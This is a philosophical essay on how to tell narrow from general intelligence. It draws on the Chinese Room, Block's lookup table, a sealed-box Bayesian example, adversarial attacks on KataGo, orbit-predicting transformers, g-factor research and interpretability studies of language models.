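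Fodor contrasted modules with the central processes by which people decide what to believe and do. Almost any fact could matter to these decisions. A doctor puzzled by a rash, for example, might need to know about the patient's job, a recent holiday or a new brand of soap. Fodor concluded that central processes can't be modules, because a module can consult only a limited stock of information. In his view, the component that selects and combines is therefore general. He doubted that anyone would explain how it works.

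In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor gave another argument against the idea that the mind is made up entirely of modules. Something has to send each problem to the right module, and because it must handle every kind of problem, it has to be less specialised than the modules.

This argument shows less than it seems to, because a component can accept every kind of problem without being able to solve any. A postal sorting machine handles letters about every subject, but it reads only the address and can't answer any of them. The system may also not need a sorter, since every module could receive every input and respond only to those it recognises. But neither arrangement deals with a problem that no module recognises, which is where Fodor's argument about the doctor is strongest.

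The engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar division of labour to AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that highly capable AI could be a large and growing collection of services, each doing a limited task, rather than a single agent with its own long-term goals. Some of the services would develop and test new ones. People could choose and combine services with help from other services. If no existing service could meet a request, the development services would try to create one that could.

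In Drexler's picture, the breadth comes mostly from this power to add services. Development may sound like a job for a general system, but he expected AI to take over research and development task by task, as separate systems proposed designs, trained them and measured the results. An assessor could examine every service, find each one limited, and still be wrong to call the collection narrow. (Large language models have since brought many abilities together in one network, although researchers have found specialised circuits inside some of them.)

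Selecting one service is usually easier than combining several. If there are ten services and requests are clearly labelled, a switchboard can route them. But if a task takes ten steps, and each step could use any of the ten services, there are 10¹⁰ possible sequences, and something has to find one that works.

A very simple mechanism can do this in principle. Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, describes a loop in which one component proposes solutions and another compares their results with the goal, until a solution is good enough or time runs out. He cites natural selection as an example, in which small changes between generations are the proposals and survival is the test. That process has produced wings and eyes without any planning.

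Trying all ten billion sequences at a thousand per second would take about 116 days, and adding a few more steps to each sequence would make the search impractical. A practical system has to use what it learns from its failures to choose the next attempt. Several simple parts might do this together, so the part that chooses need not be general. But if the system as a whole can't work out how to solve an unfamiliar problem, adding more narrow parts only increases the number of familiar problems it can solve.

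### The man in the Chinese Room

The most famous argument about a whole and its parts is about understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and he identifies them only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says he would still understand nothing of the stories, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

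According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. Now "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", and he still doesn't know what any of the symbols mean.

Copeland thinks the original argument commits the part-whole fallacy, since it infers what the system can't do from what the man can't do, as in the case of the cleaner. In a later version of the comparison, a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but his organisation might. The computer scientist Robert Damper objects in *The Chinese Room Argument* that company law creates such organisations to act on people's behalf, which makes them quite unlike the room. That is a reason to doubt that the room resembles a company.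 But Copeland's point is about logic, and one case in which a whole has something its part lacks is enough to show that the inference is invalid.

Once the man memorises the rules, the system is part of him instead of the other way round. Copeland says Searle's argument then needs the principle that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it either. In Copeland's counterexample, researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's brain without harming his other faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, which deals with statements about the past and future. The man can't follow the proofs when he sees them on a screen, although a part of him is producing them.

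Searle can hardly reply that the kidnapped man can now do the proofs without realising it, because his own argument relies on believing the man in the room when he says he doesn't understand Chinese. The philosophers Ned Block and David Cole go further than Copeland. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare the memorised case to two people in one head, only one of whom speaks Chinese.

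Searle replies that the supposed Chinese speaker would know only that one squiggle follows another, and would have no idea that a certain symbol refers to hamburgers. He also argues that if suitable inputs, outputs and a program were enough for understanding, we would have to say that a stomach understands, because someone could describe digestion as information processing. Finally, he objects that the systems reply simply assumes that the system understands. Copeland agrees with this objection, and claims only that Searle hasn't proved that the system doesn't understand. Copeland seems right about the logic, but this leaves open whether the room understands anything.

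For general intelligence, though, the argument matters much less. Searle grants that the answers in Chinese and English are equally good from outside, so he accepts that the room can do the task. His argument also doesn't depend on how much the room can do. Its immediate target was a program by the computer scientist Roger Schank and his colleagues, which answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man in a restaurant ate his hamburger, but Searle meant it to apply just as well to a program that could discuss anything. On the working definition, the first program is narrow and the second might be general, so concluding that neither understands doesn't help us tell narrow systems from general ones.

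The working definition of general intelligence does not require consciousness. Dennett reported a thought experiment in which people operate a giant robot from inside it, using offices and telephones. Lawrence Davis devised it to raise the question of whether the robot could feel pain. If the robot could plan a journey and learn a card game from the rules, it would have much of what the definition requires, whether or not it could feel pain.

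A skilled part doesn't help a system reach its own goals if the rest of the system can't use what the part produces. In the memorised version, for example, the man might receive a note in Chinese saying that his sandwich is poisoned, write back a polite thank-you, and then eat the sandwich. He contains something that can converse about poison, but he can't use it to protect himself.

### Block's table of conversations

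In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored a sensible reply for every point in every conversation, up to a certain length, that an interrogator might have with it. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Within its time limit it would converse like an intelligent person, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a similar device in 1956.

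Block used the example to defend psychologism, his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even if only one of them were intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its use of language shows this, rather than its internal workings. Looking more closely at behaviour has some merit, because the programmers had to finish the machine's table of replies at some point, and an interrogator could ask about this morning's news. To prepare for that, they would have had to foresee every possible morning. But Block could stipulate that they did, and then we would again have to ask what goes on inside the machine.

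Neither Block's machine nor Dennett's team has a part that reasons. But the simple workers in Dennett's team pass results to one another and jointly work out something that nobody had worked out before, while Block's machine only finds an entry and prints it. We therefore can't dismiss a system just because none of its parts reasons. We have to look at what the parts do together.

The accounts of intelligence in the previous section differ on this machine. Legg and Hutter count only results, so they would give it full credit for conversations. Chollet would give it no credit because it learns nothing. Torres Montoya sides with Chollet. He compares a system that recognises each environment and retrieves the best known solution with one that has to generate and test solutions. The first performs better, but he calls only the second intelligent.

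The example has less force against real systems because a lookup table for open-ended conversation would be too large to build. A table of all 810 billion products of two six-digit numbers, at five bytes each, would take up about four terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. But if an interrogator has 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, there are 10⁶⁰ possible conversations after 20 turns, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Reliable success across open-ended conversation would therefore have to come from something other than a table, although a perfect record at multiplication might well come from one.

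### Where does the system end?

Block credits the machine's replies to its programmers, who are not part of the machine. If we assessed the programmers and the table together, that system would certainly be general. The accountant's calculator raises the same problem of where to draw the system's boundary, on a smaller scale.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the body. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, whose memory works normally, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts its contents, and accepted the information when he wrote it down.

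Barack and Jaegle adapt the example to ask what enables someone to find his way. In their version, Otto has no notebook but eventually reaches a museum in Manhattan, because the street grid limits how lost he can get. Notto, who has a notebook, gets there sooner. Wotto, who has lost his phone in the woods, can only wander. Since the same sort of person succeeds or fails depending on his surroundings, Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence belongs to the agent and its context together.

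Barack and Jaegle see that this could count too much as part of a system. Otto can't navigate without oxygen, but it would be odd to count oxygen as part of his intelligence. So they propose that a system should include, besides the agent, only what the agent needs for the task at hand and doesn't need for other kinds of task. This excludes oxygen, which Otto also needs for tennis and mathematics. But it would also exclude a notebook he used for everything, even though that notebook would be more closely involved in his thinking than one that held only maps. They don't claim that their conditions settle every case.

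Three simpler criteria are whether a thing is always available, whether the whole controls it, and who made it. The next table applies them to the examples so far and to a spreadsheet the accountant writes to calculate payroll.

| Candidate part | Constantly available? | Does the whole control it? | Who made it? | Count it as a part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant's own calculator | Yes, at work | Yes, she decides when to use it and can reject a result | A manufacturer | Yes, when assessing her work |
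| A calculator she borrows once | No | Yes, briefly | A manufacturer | Only for that calculation |
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes, he writes in it and consults it | A manufacturer, but Otto wrote the entries | Yes |
| Chinese rules the man has memorised | Yes | Partly, since he can stop, but he can't use what the replies mean | Programmers | Yes for answering questions, no for pursuing his own goals |
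| Theorem prover in the kidnapped man's brain | Yes | No | The kidnappers | No, although it is inside his head |
| The accountant's spreadsheet | Until she hands it over | Until she hands it over | The accountant | Yes, until then |

Control seems to matter most. The theorem prover is in the kidnapped man's brain, closer to him than any notebook could be, yet it adds nothing to what he can achieve because he can't direct it or use its results. This also helps answer Copeland's counterexample, since the part of the man's brain that can prove theorems does not belong to the system he uses to solve problems.

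A general system's reliability depends partly on how often its narrow parts are available. Suppose the accountant has the accuracies from the sealed-box example, 0.99999 with a calculator and 0.99 with a pencil. If her calculator is missing for one product in ten, her overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99999 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.999. She now makes a mistake about once in 1,000 products instead of once in 100,000. An assessor who tested her only on days when she had the calculator would overestimate her accuracy in ordinary work.

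Who made a part matters least in deciding whether it belongs to a system. People's eyes are part of them though they didn't make them, and a chair that a carpenter made and sold is not part of him. But who made a part can be evidence of how general the system is. Someone who uses a spreadsheet may know only which button to press, whereas someone who wrote it for an unfamiliar job had to work out what the job required.

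Torres Montoya thinks the purpose of general intelligence is to find some solution to a new problem and then, if necessary, to make an efficient narrow one. He gives the example of learning a movement, which takes thought at first and none after enough practice. He also says that a general system can beat a narrow one at the narrow one's task only by creating a better narrow one. But it could also borrow one, as the accountant does with her calculator. Still, if he is even roughly right, we should expect general systems to contain dependable narrow parts, because they will keep making them.

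An accountant's payroll spreadsheet is a specialised part of a general system while she runs it, corrects it and updates it when the tax rules change. If she retires and the office leaves it running unattended, it becomes a narrow system doing the same task, and its payslips will look the same until the tax rules change.

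## Can behaviour show which case we are looking at?

The sealed box has now multiplied 1,000 pairs of six-digit numbers without a mistake. This nearly rules out a person with pencil and paper (case C), and leaves a 0.75 probability that the box contains a pocket calculator (case A) and a 0.25 probability that it contains a person using one (case B). More multiplication won't help distinguish A from B, so the observer instead asks how to get a piano up a narrow staircase.

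### One question about something else

Suppose the calculator has a probability of 0.001 of returning a sensible answer. The person has a probability of 0.9, since she might misread the question or be too busy to reply. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.) The observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what happened:

- After a sensible answer, this gives 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.00075 for A and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for B, so B rises to about 0.997.
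- After no sensible answer, it gives 0.75 × 0.999 ≈ 0.749 for A and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for B, so A rises to about 0.97.

The response to one question about a piano is stronger evidence about whether the box contains a general system than a thousand correct products. The perfect run of products only halved the odds that it does, whereas a sensible answer about the piano multiplies them by 900. A failure to answer sensibly is weaker evidence and divides the odds by about 10, because people fail to answer questions for many reasons.

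Whether asking again helps depends on whether the person's failures are independent. If they are, a second failure raises A to about 0.997. But suppose the 0.1 is entirely the chance that her employer has told her not to chat. Under that instruction she would ignore every question, so even a hundred failures would leave A close to its value after one.

The answer to the question also has to be hard to guess. Suppose the observer asks a yes-or-no question, and the narrow device says yes or no at random to anything that isn't a multiplication. A correct answer then raises B only to 0.375.

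### When the question cannot be put

Suppose the box accepts only numbers. The observer can't ask about the piano and neither A nor B would answer, so the probabilities stay at 0.75 and 0.25. The person inside may be able to cook, speak Greek and repair bicycles, but a general system behind a narrow interface looks like a narrow one. The payroll clerks are in the same position if their clients see only payslips.

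A client might send a message in code. If A is 01 and Z is 26, the number 191,519 spells SOS, and someone in the box who noticed could send back a number that spelled a reply. A reply would be excellent evidence against a calculator. Silence would be almost no evidence for one, because hardly anyone who copies out products all day looks for words in them. In general, a system may be able to do more than its behaviour shows.

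### Five tests, and narrow systems that could pass them

A client who can send any message has more options. The table applies five of them to the box, assuming that the calculator has room for twelve digits, enough for any product of two six-digit numbers.

| Test | Example | Calculator | Person, with or without a calculator | A narrow system that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the task slightly | Multiply seven-digit numbers | Runs out of digits | Splits the numbers and combines the results | A calculator with a longer display |
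| Change the goal | Give the product plus one | Gives the product | Adds one | A programmable calculator |
| Interrupt the routine | Send a second pair before the first answer is out | Loses the first pair | Finishes one and then does the other | A calculator that queues its inputs |
| Teach something new | Give three examples of an invented operation | Goes on multiplying | Probably works out the operation | A program that fits simple formulas to examples |
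| Set an unannounced task from elsewhere | Ask about the piano | Gives no sensible answer | Usually suggests something | One whose builders happened to store an answer |

The calculator fails all five tests and the person will probably pass them, so any one of them could separate A from the other two cases. But a pass doesn't prove a system is general, because a narrow system could pass each test if its builders had prepared for it. Builders can prepare for the first four fairly easily once they know what the client will ask, but they would need luck to prepare for the last.

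The ability to change goals is particularly easy to build in. Anyone can give a thermostat a new goal by turning the dial, and it will hold 17°C as steadily as it held 20°C. An engineer could make a chess program try to lose by reversing the sign of its scores. Taking on a new goal is better evidence of generality when the goal is of a kind the builders didn't provide for. For example, a chess player who agrees to make the game last exactly until her opponent's train leaves has to take account of the train's departure time as well as the position on the board.

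### Small changes in the game of Go

The best-known evidence about small changes comes from KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers could test how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings. Training them took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

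One attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all. After Wang and colleagues blocked this method, they trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The second attacker won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo is superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

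The attackers lose to human amateurs. They are an extreme example of success that depends on the stated conditions, since the second attacker very reliably beats KataGo but is bad at Go. To a human, the change from an ordinary game is small. Human experts have learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Repairing the weakness proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences:

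- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but further training of that attacker brought its win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing that the defence had used.
- Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting, with less than 5% of the defender's computing.
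- They also built a strong Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the original type was to blame. It lost to ring attacks too.

These results show that little of KataGo's training carried over from one version of the attack to the next, though they describe the programs of 2024 and later defences may have done better. The rings differed in size, position and contents, but Tseng and colleagues say that people find all the versions about equally easy to handle. A person who lost this way could be told in one sentence what had happened, and would watch for rings from then on.

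Small changes can therefore show that an excellent record depends on familiar conditions, but they don't show that the system is narrow. People have weak spots too, and nobody has been able to search for a grandmaster's by running an attacker against a copy of their brain millions of times. Surviving such a search wouldn't show that a program was general either, because a Go program with no exploitable weaknesses would still play only Go.

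### Interrupting a wasp

In Lex Newman's example, the wasp *Sphex* inspected her burrow again every time someone moved her cricket. This seems to show that an interruption can expose a mechanical routine, but in *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the example to its origins and found that the evidence had always been mixed.

The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. In the same account, he described a second colony of the same species, where the wasps gave up the routine after two or three tries and pulled the cricket straight in. The next day, at another site, a wasp repeated the routine every time. Fabre treated the second colony as an exception. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested a related wasp on three days, and each time she abandoned the inspection after at most seven repetitions.

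A popular science book of 1931 described both results in one paragraph. Keijzer thinks the engineer Dean Wooldridge probably found the story there, but Wooldridge's 1963 retelling left out the Peckhams. Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made Wooldridge's version famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

The most systematic test Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen places around the burrow, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Wasps of the same species, given the same treatment, can therefore look like machines or like quick learners depending on which ones an observer watches.

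The repetition may also make sense. Brockmann thought that going back inside was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can get stuck in the burrow when the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner found that some wasps of another species need to go inside to turn round. A pilot interrupted forty times might also restart her checklist forty times, and she would have a good reason.

An interruption can thus help an observer distinguish a fixed sequence of actions from one that adjusts, but only if the observer knows what the repeated step is for. It reveals little about the range of tasks an animal can learn. A wasp that pulls the cricket in after three tries has learned something about crickets and burrows, but we wouldn't expect her to learn an unrelated task. A wasp that gets stuck on one task may still be flexible in others. One species repeated the moved-prey routine up to twenty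 times, yet the biologist Gerard Baerends and his future wife showed that it maintains several nests at once and uses a single inspection of each to adjust that nest's food supply for the rest of the day or longer.

### Teaching a predictor of orbits about gravity

A system's response to new teaching can reveal what it learned before. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, in an experiment modelled on a step in the history of physics. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by fitting their paths to ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws gave the same paths but also explained them and applied to many other problems. A good forecast of a planet's position could therefore come from either kind of knowledge.

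Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with a fit above 0.9999, where 1 is exact. They then trained it further on a related quantity, the gravitational force on a planet. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly.

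To find out what rule the model was following, Vafa and colleagues trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. On five different samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three did not include distance. When they repeated the exercise with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search produced Newton's law every time.

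They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games were good at predicting legal moves. If such a network had learned to track the board, then in any new task that depends only on the board, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board by different moves. The trained networks scored between 0.56 and 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect agreement. When one of them learned to reconstruct the board from the moves, its boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones, which was enough for its original task.

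These results are strong evidence that a network can make excellent predictions without knowledge that carries over to closely related questions. They don't show that such a network could never acquire that knowledge. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of the failure on how the original experiment represented space. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours.

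Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. A transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it calculated forces instead, as Newton had. Transformers can therefore predict orbits accurately by either method, and design changes that contain no information about gravity can determine which one they use.

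The model in the original experiment was also a specialist, trained only on orbits. Kepler did not find Newton's law of gravitation either, though he was generally intelligent on any ordinary view. So a failure like this shows what a system has learned about one subject, and assessing its generality requires testing it on others.

### A task nobody announced

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, defines general intelligence by that kind of test. In *General intelligence test*, he proposes calling a system generally intelligent if it doesn't behave stupidly in a new environment. He starts from the worry that a narrow program could pass Turing's imitation game. He could write a program to pass if he knew the questions in advance, and the enormous number of recorded conversations on the internet might let a narrow program pass even if he didn't.

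Armstrong therefore wants the examiner to choose a task the system wasn't built for, without announcing it beforehand. The particular task matters less than the fact that it could have been almost anything, because only a general system could be relied on to cope. He would even let the examiner change the rules or cheat.

Some of his readers objected that he had not defined "stupidly", and he agreed that it was not yet well defined. One suggested that it might mean failing to achieve a substantial part of one's explicit goals. Another asked what would happen to a human in a world where anything that has happened becomes less likely to happen again. People also do badly in ordinary settings that are new to them, for example when someone who has never seen a web page's code has to find a typo in it.

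Armstrong accepts that people are stupid in many areas and concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree. This is sensible, but it makes a single failure harder to interpret. *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence* notes that autism can impair someone's social skills while leaving their general intelligence intact, and that general intelligence may not make up for the impairment. An examiner who tested such a person only on a social task could wrongly conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Testing several unrelated areas would be safer.

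The essay on autism also explains why the examiner shouldn't rely on a task just because it seems to need general intelligence. Watson, an IBM computer system, beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* According to the essay, AI researchers of earlier decades would have thought that only a general intelligence could do this, yet Watson was plainly not one. The questions covered a very wide range of subjects, but each called for a short factual answer.

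### Skills that someone added on

In the discussion of his test, Armstrong also suggested that a system built for language would give huge evidence of general intelligence if it could control a mechanical arm well enough to catch a ball. A reader replied that someone could attach a narrow program for tracking balls. Armstrong answered that a system's origin mattered for this reason, because we could be sure it had real general intelligence only if it had developed the skill without such additions.

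The reader thought this condition was sufficient but not necessary. People would fail it, since they have dedicated machinery for vision and speech that general reasoning couldn't begin to replace. Armstrong conceded that his criteria were unfair to AI, and said he could not think of a test with both good sensitivity and good specificity. General systems rarely fail a sensitive test, and narrow systems rarely pass a specific one. In the sealed-box example, the piano question had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999, but only because the one narrow system on the list was a calculator.

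The reader's argument was more convincing. Banning additions would exclude case B, and the accountant doesn't lose her general intelligence when she picks up a calculator. Armstrong's point still holds for the narrower question of whether a particular success is evidence of general ability. To answer that, we need to know whether someone supplied the skill ready-made.

To tell B from C, an observer has to look for traces of how each person did the work. Taking away the calculator would make the person who relied on it slower and less accurate, but wouldn't affect the person using a pencil. Timing might also help, because 400,000 × 200,000 takes a few seconds on paper and 748,391 × 562,847 takes minutes, while both take about equally long to type into a calculator.

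Mistakes can be even more revealing. If someone presses a wrong key, the answer will be the exact product of two numbers that differ slightly from the ones sent in. Working on paper produces other errors, such as a forgotten carry. In Turing's sample exchange, the respondent gives a sum as 105,621 instead of 105,721, which is what someone would get by forgetting to carry a 1 into the hundreds column. But Turing's example also shows the limit of this method, since the respondent may have been a machine making mistakes on purpose.

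### Does doing well at one thing go with doing well at others?

Psychologists who study general intelligence usually test many people rather than one. They give each person a range of tasks and check whether those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. People show this pattern consistently, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, accounts for about 40% of the variation in their scores. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, reports that several studies of other animals have found a similar factor, which accounts for 30% to 60% of the variation.

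Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call the presence of general intelligence a major evolutionary puzzle. Not every study finds a single factor in animals. *A Modular Mind?* describes a test of children and chimpanzees on 15 kinds of physical and social task, in which a single factor was not enough to account for the chimpanzees' results.

Critics also question what such a factor would mean. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object that general intelligence in this sense is a statistical abstraction, and that a pattern in test scores doesn't justify conclusions about the processes behind them. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a related objection in the title of their commentary, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. According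 to the study of wild birds, different sets of tasks can also give different estimates of the factor, and several tasks may depend on one shared mechanism, such as learning by association, that is far from fully general.

A drawer of old calculators shows how the statistics could mislead. Some have fresh batteries and some have nearly flat ones, so those that fail at addition also tend to fail at multiplication and square roots. Scores on the different tasks would be correlated, and one factor would account for most of the variation, even though none of the calculators is generally intelligent. Conversely, a group of equally able people would show no such factor, because their scores would hardly vary.

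This is because *g* measures a feature of the population sample and not the generality of any single agent, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out. The sealed box is only one system. Knowing that people who multiply well also tend to reason well would help if we already knew that the box contained a person, but that is what we are trying to find out.

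Animal research gives no reason to think that specialized modules exclude general ability. *Coexistence of general intelligence and specialized modules* (2017), another commentary on Burkart and colleagues, agrees with them that an animal can have both.

### Testing tasks and testing abilities

AI researchers can evaluate a system in two ways. A *task* evaluation measures how well it does a particular job, such as reading X-rays. An *ability* evaluation tries to measure something that many jobs draw on, such as spatial reasoning. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) discuss a proposal by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo that specialised systems need task evaluations and general systems need ability evaluations.

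The proposal is reasonable when we already know whether a system is narrow or general, but it doesn't help with the sealed box, because we would need to know that before choosing how to test it. Meertens and colleagues object instead that the division between narrow and general doesn't match real systems very well. A delivery robot may have only one job, but it has to cope with crowds, bad weather and blocked pavements. Testing it on a single route would show little about how it behaves when something goes wrong.

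They say a system has an ability if it succeeds reliably, across varied conditions, when it tries, and if that success isn't a coincidence or the result of memorising the test. On this account, reliability is part of having an ability, which is the opposite of what premise 2 would suggest. They recommend testing each ability with several different tasks adapted to the system, much as biologists adapt a test of the same skill for animals with beaks and animals with paws.

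Their account also separates competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. An intelligent system can fail a test that doesn't suit it, and a system without the ability can succeed by luck. Using varied tasks reduces both risks. Meertens and colleagues present this as a framework for others to develop, and leave the choice of tasks and measurements open.

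Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give a working example of ability evaluation in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They drew up 18 scales for the demands a question makes, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions on these scales, after checking that its ratings agreed well with people's. They gave the same questions to 15 language models, from very old ones up to OpenAI's o1.

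A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In one illustration, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the system to fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the system's ability there is only 2. We could not have predicted this from an average score, such as 79.8% on a mathematics test, because that number is the same for the easiest question and the hardest.

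Two of the scales address problems that also arise with the multiplication box. One measures how unusual a question is, because a model may answer a familiar question from memory. The other measures volume, because getting ten easy additions all correct is harder than getting one correct but requires no more mathematical ability. A person who gets each addition right with probability 0.99 will get all ten right only about 90% of the time.

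Zhou and colleagues then used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly. They measured how often a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.84 for new questions from tasks the predictor had seen, 0.81 for new tasks, and 0.75 for new benchmarks (standard collections of test questions).

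These results count against any simple link between predictability and narrowness. Success was easiest to predict for GPT-4o, at 0.88, and harder for two much weaker models, Babbage and Davinci, at 0.79 and 0.77. This gap may be partly because the test had few questions easy enough for the weak models. But all the models tested are language models, so the comparison doesn't show whether general systems are more or less predictable than calculators.

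The fall to 0.75 matters for testing generality because it occurs on the questions that differ most from those used to build the predictor. Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to gaps in their data, which covered only 63 tasks, and expect wider coverage to help. Their scales also describe a model only by the questions it can answer, so two models that succeeded on the same questions would get the same profile, even if one multiplied with its general ability and the other had a separate part for multiplication.

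## Can looking inside the system show it?

Anyone who opens the sealed box can see whether it holds a calculator, a person with a calculator or a person with a pencil. Brains and language models are harder to inspect, because a part that multiplies looks like its neighbours. To find such parts, researchers mainly either disable a component and see which abilities fail, or trace the internal activity that leads to a particular answer.

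### Disabling a component

A researcher can test the system on several tasks, switch off one component and repeat the tests. In a language model, the component is usually a group of neurons, small computing units that each produce a number in response to the text. To switch a neuron off, the researcher can set its number to zero, to its average, or to the value it would have had for a different problem. A careful researcher also switches off the same number of randomly chosen neurons, to check whether any damage would have the same effect. With people, researchers have to rely on patients who already have brain damage from a stroke, tumour or injury.

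Cases A, B and C lead us to expect different results when someone disables whatever does the multiplying:

- In case A, the narrow system stops multiplying and has no other abilities to lose.
- In case B, multiplication fails or gets worse, and the system's other abilities survive.
- In case C, other abilities suffer too, because the system was using them to multiply.

When damage spoils one task and spares another, researchers call the result a dissociation. A single dissociation is weak evidence for a specialised part, because the spoiled task may just be harder. Suppose long multiplication and naming pictures both draw on a shared resource, such as attention. Multiplication needs 80 units of it, naming needs 30, and a healthy person has 100. An injury that leaves 50 units will spoil multiplication and spare naming, even though neither task has its own specialised part.

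In a double dissociation, damage to one part of a system impairs, say, multiplication but not picture naming, while damage to another part impairs picture naming but not multiplication. A single shared resource can't explain this, because anyone with enough of it for the more demanding task could also do the other. The two tasks must therefore depend on at least partly different things. They may still share a great deal, as two lamps with separate bulbs share a power supply.

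### Tracing an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model often do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers did not try to read them directly. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model. It had 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or capital cities.
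2. They gave it a prompt and calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer.
3. They dropped the weak connections and grouped related features, which left a diagram small enough to read.
4. They changed the corresponding activity in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as the diagram predicted.

In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and correctly answered Austin. The diagram showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, although the diagram also showed a parallel shortcut.

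The fourth step is essential because the readable network is an imperfect copy. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they drew their published examples from these successes.

### Two networks in the human brain

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues locate a person's language areas by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences are mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere, and they respond much less to arithmetic or music.

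*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence that patients whose damage is confined to these areas have badly impaired language but can largely still calculate, reason and work out what other people think. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* cites lesion studies that support this. Such a patient might fail Descartes's test of answering whatever anyone says, and an examiner who relied on conversation could badly underestimate what the patient can do.

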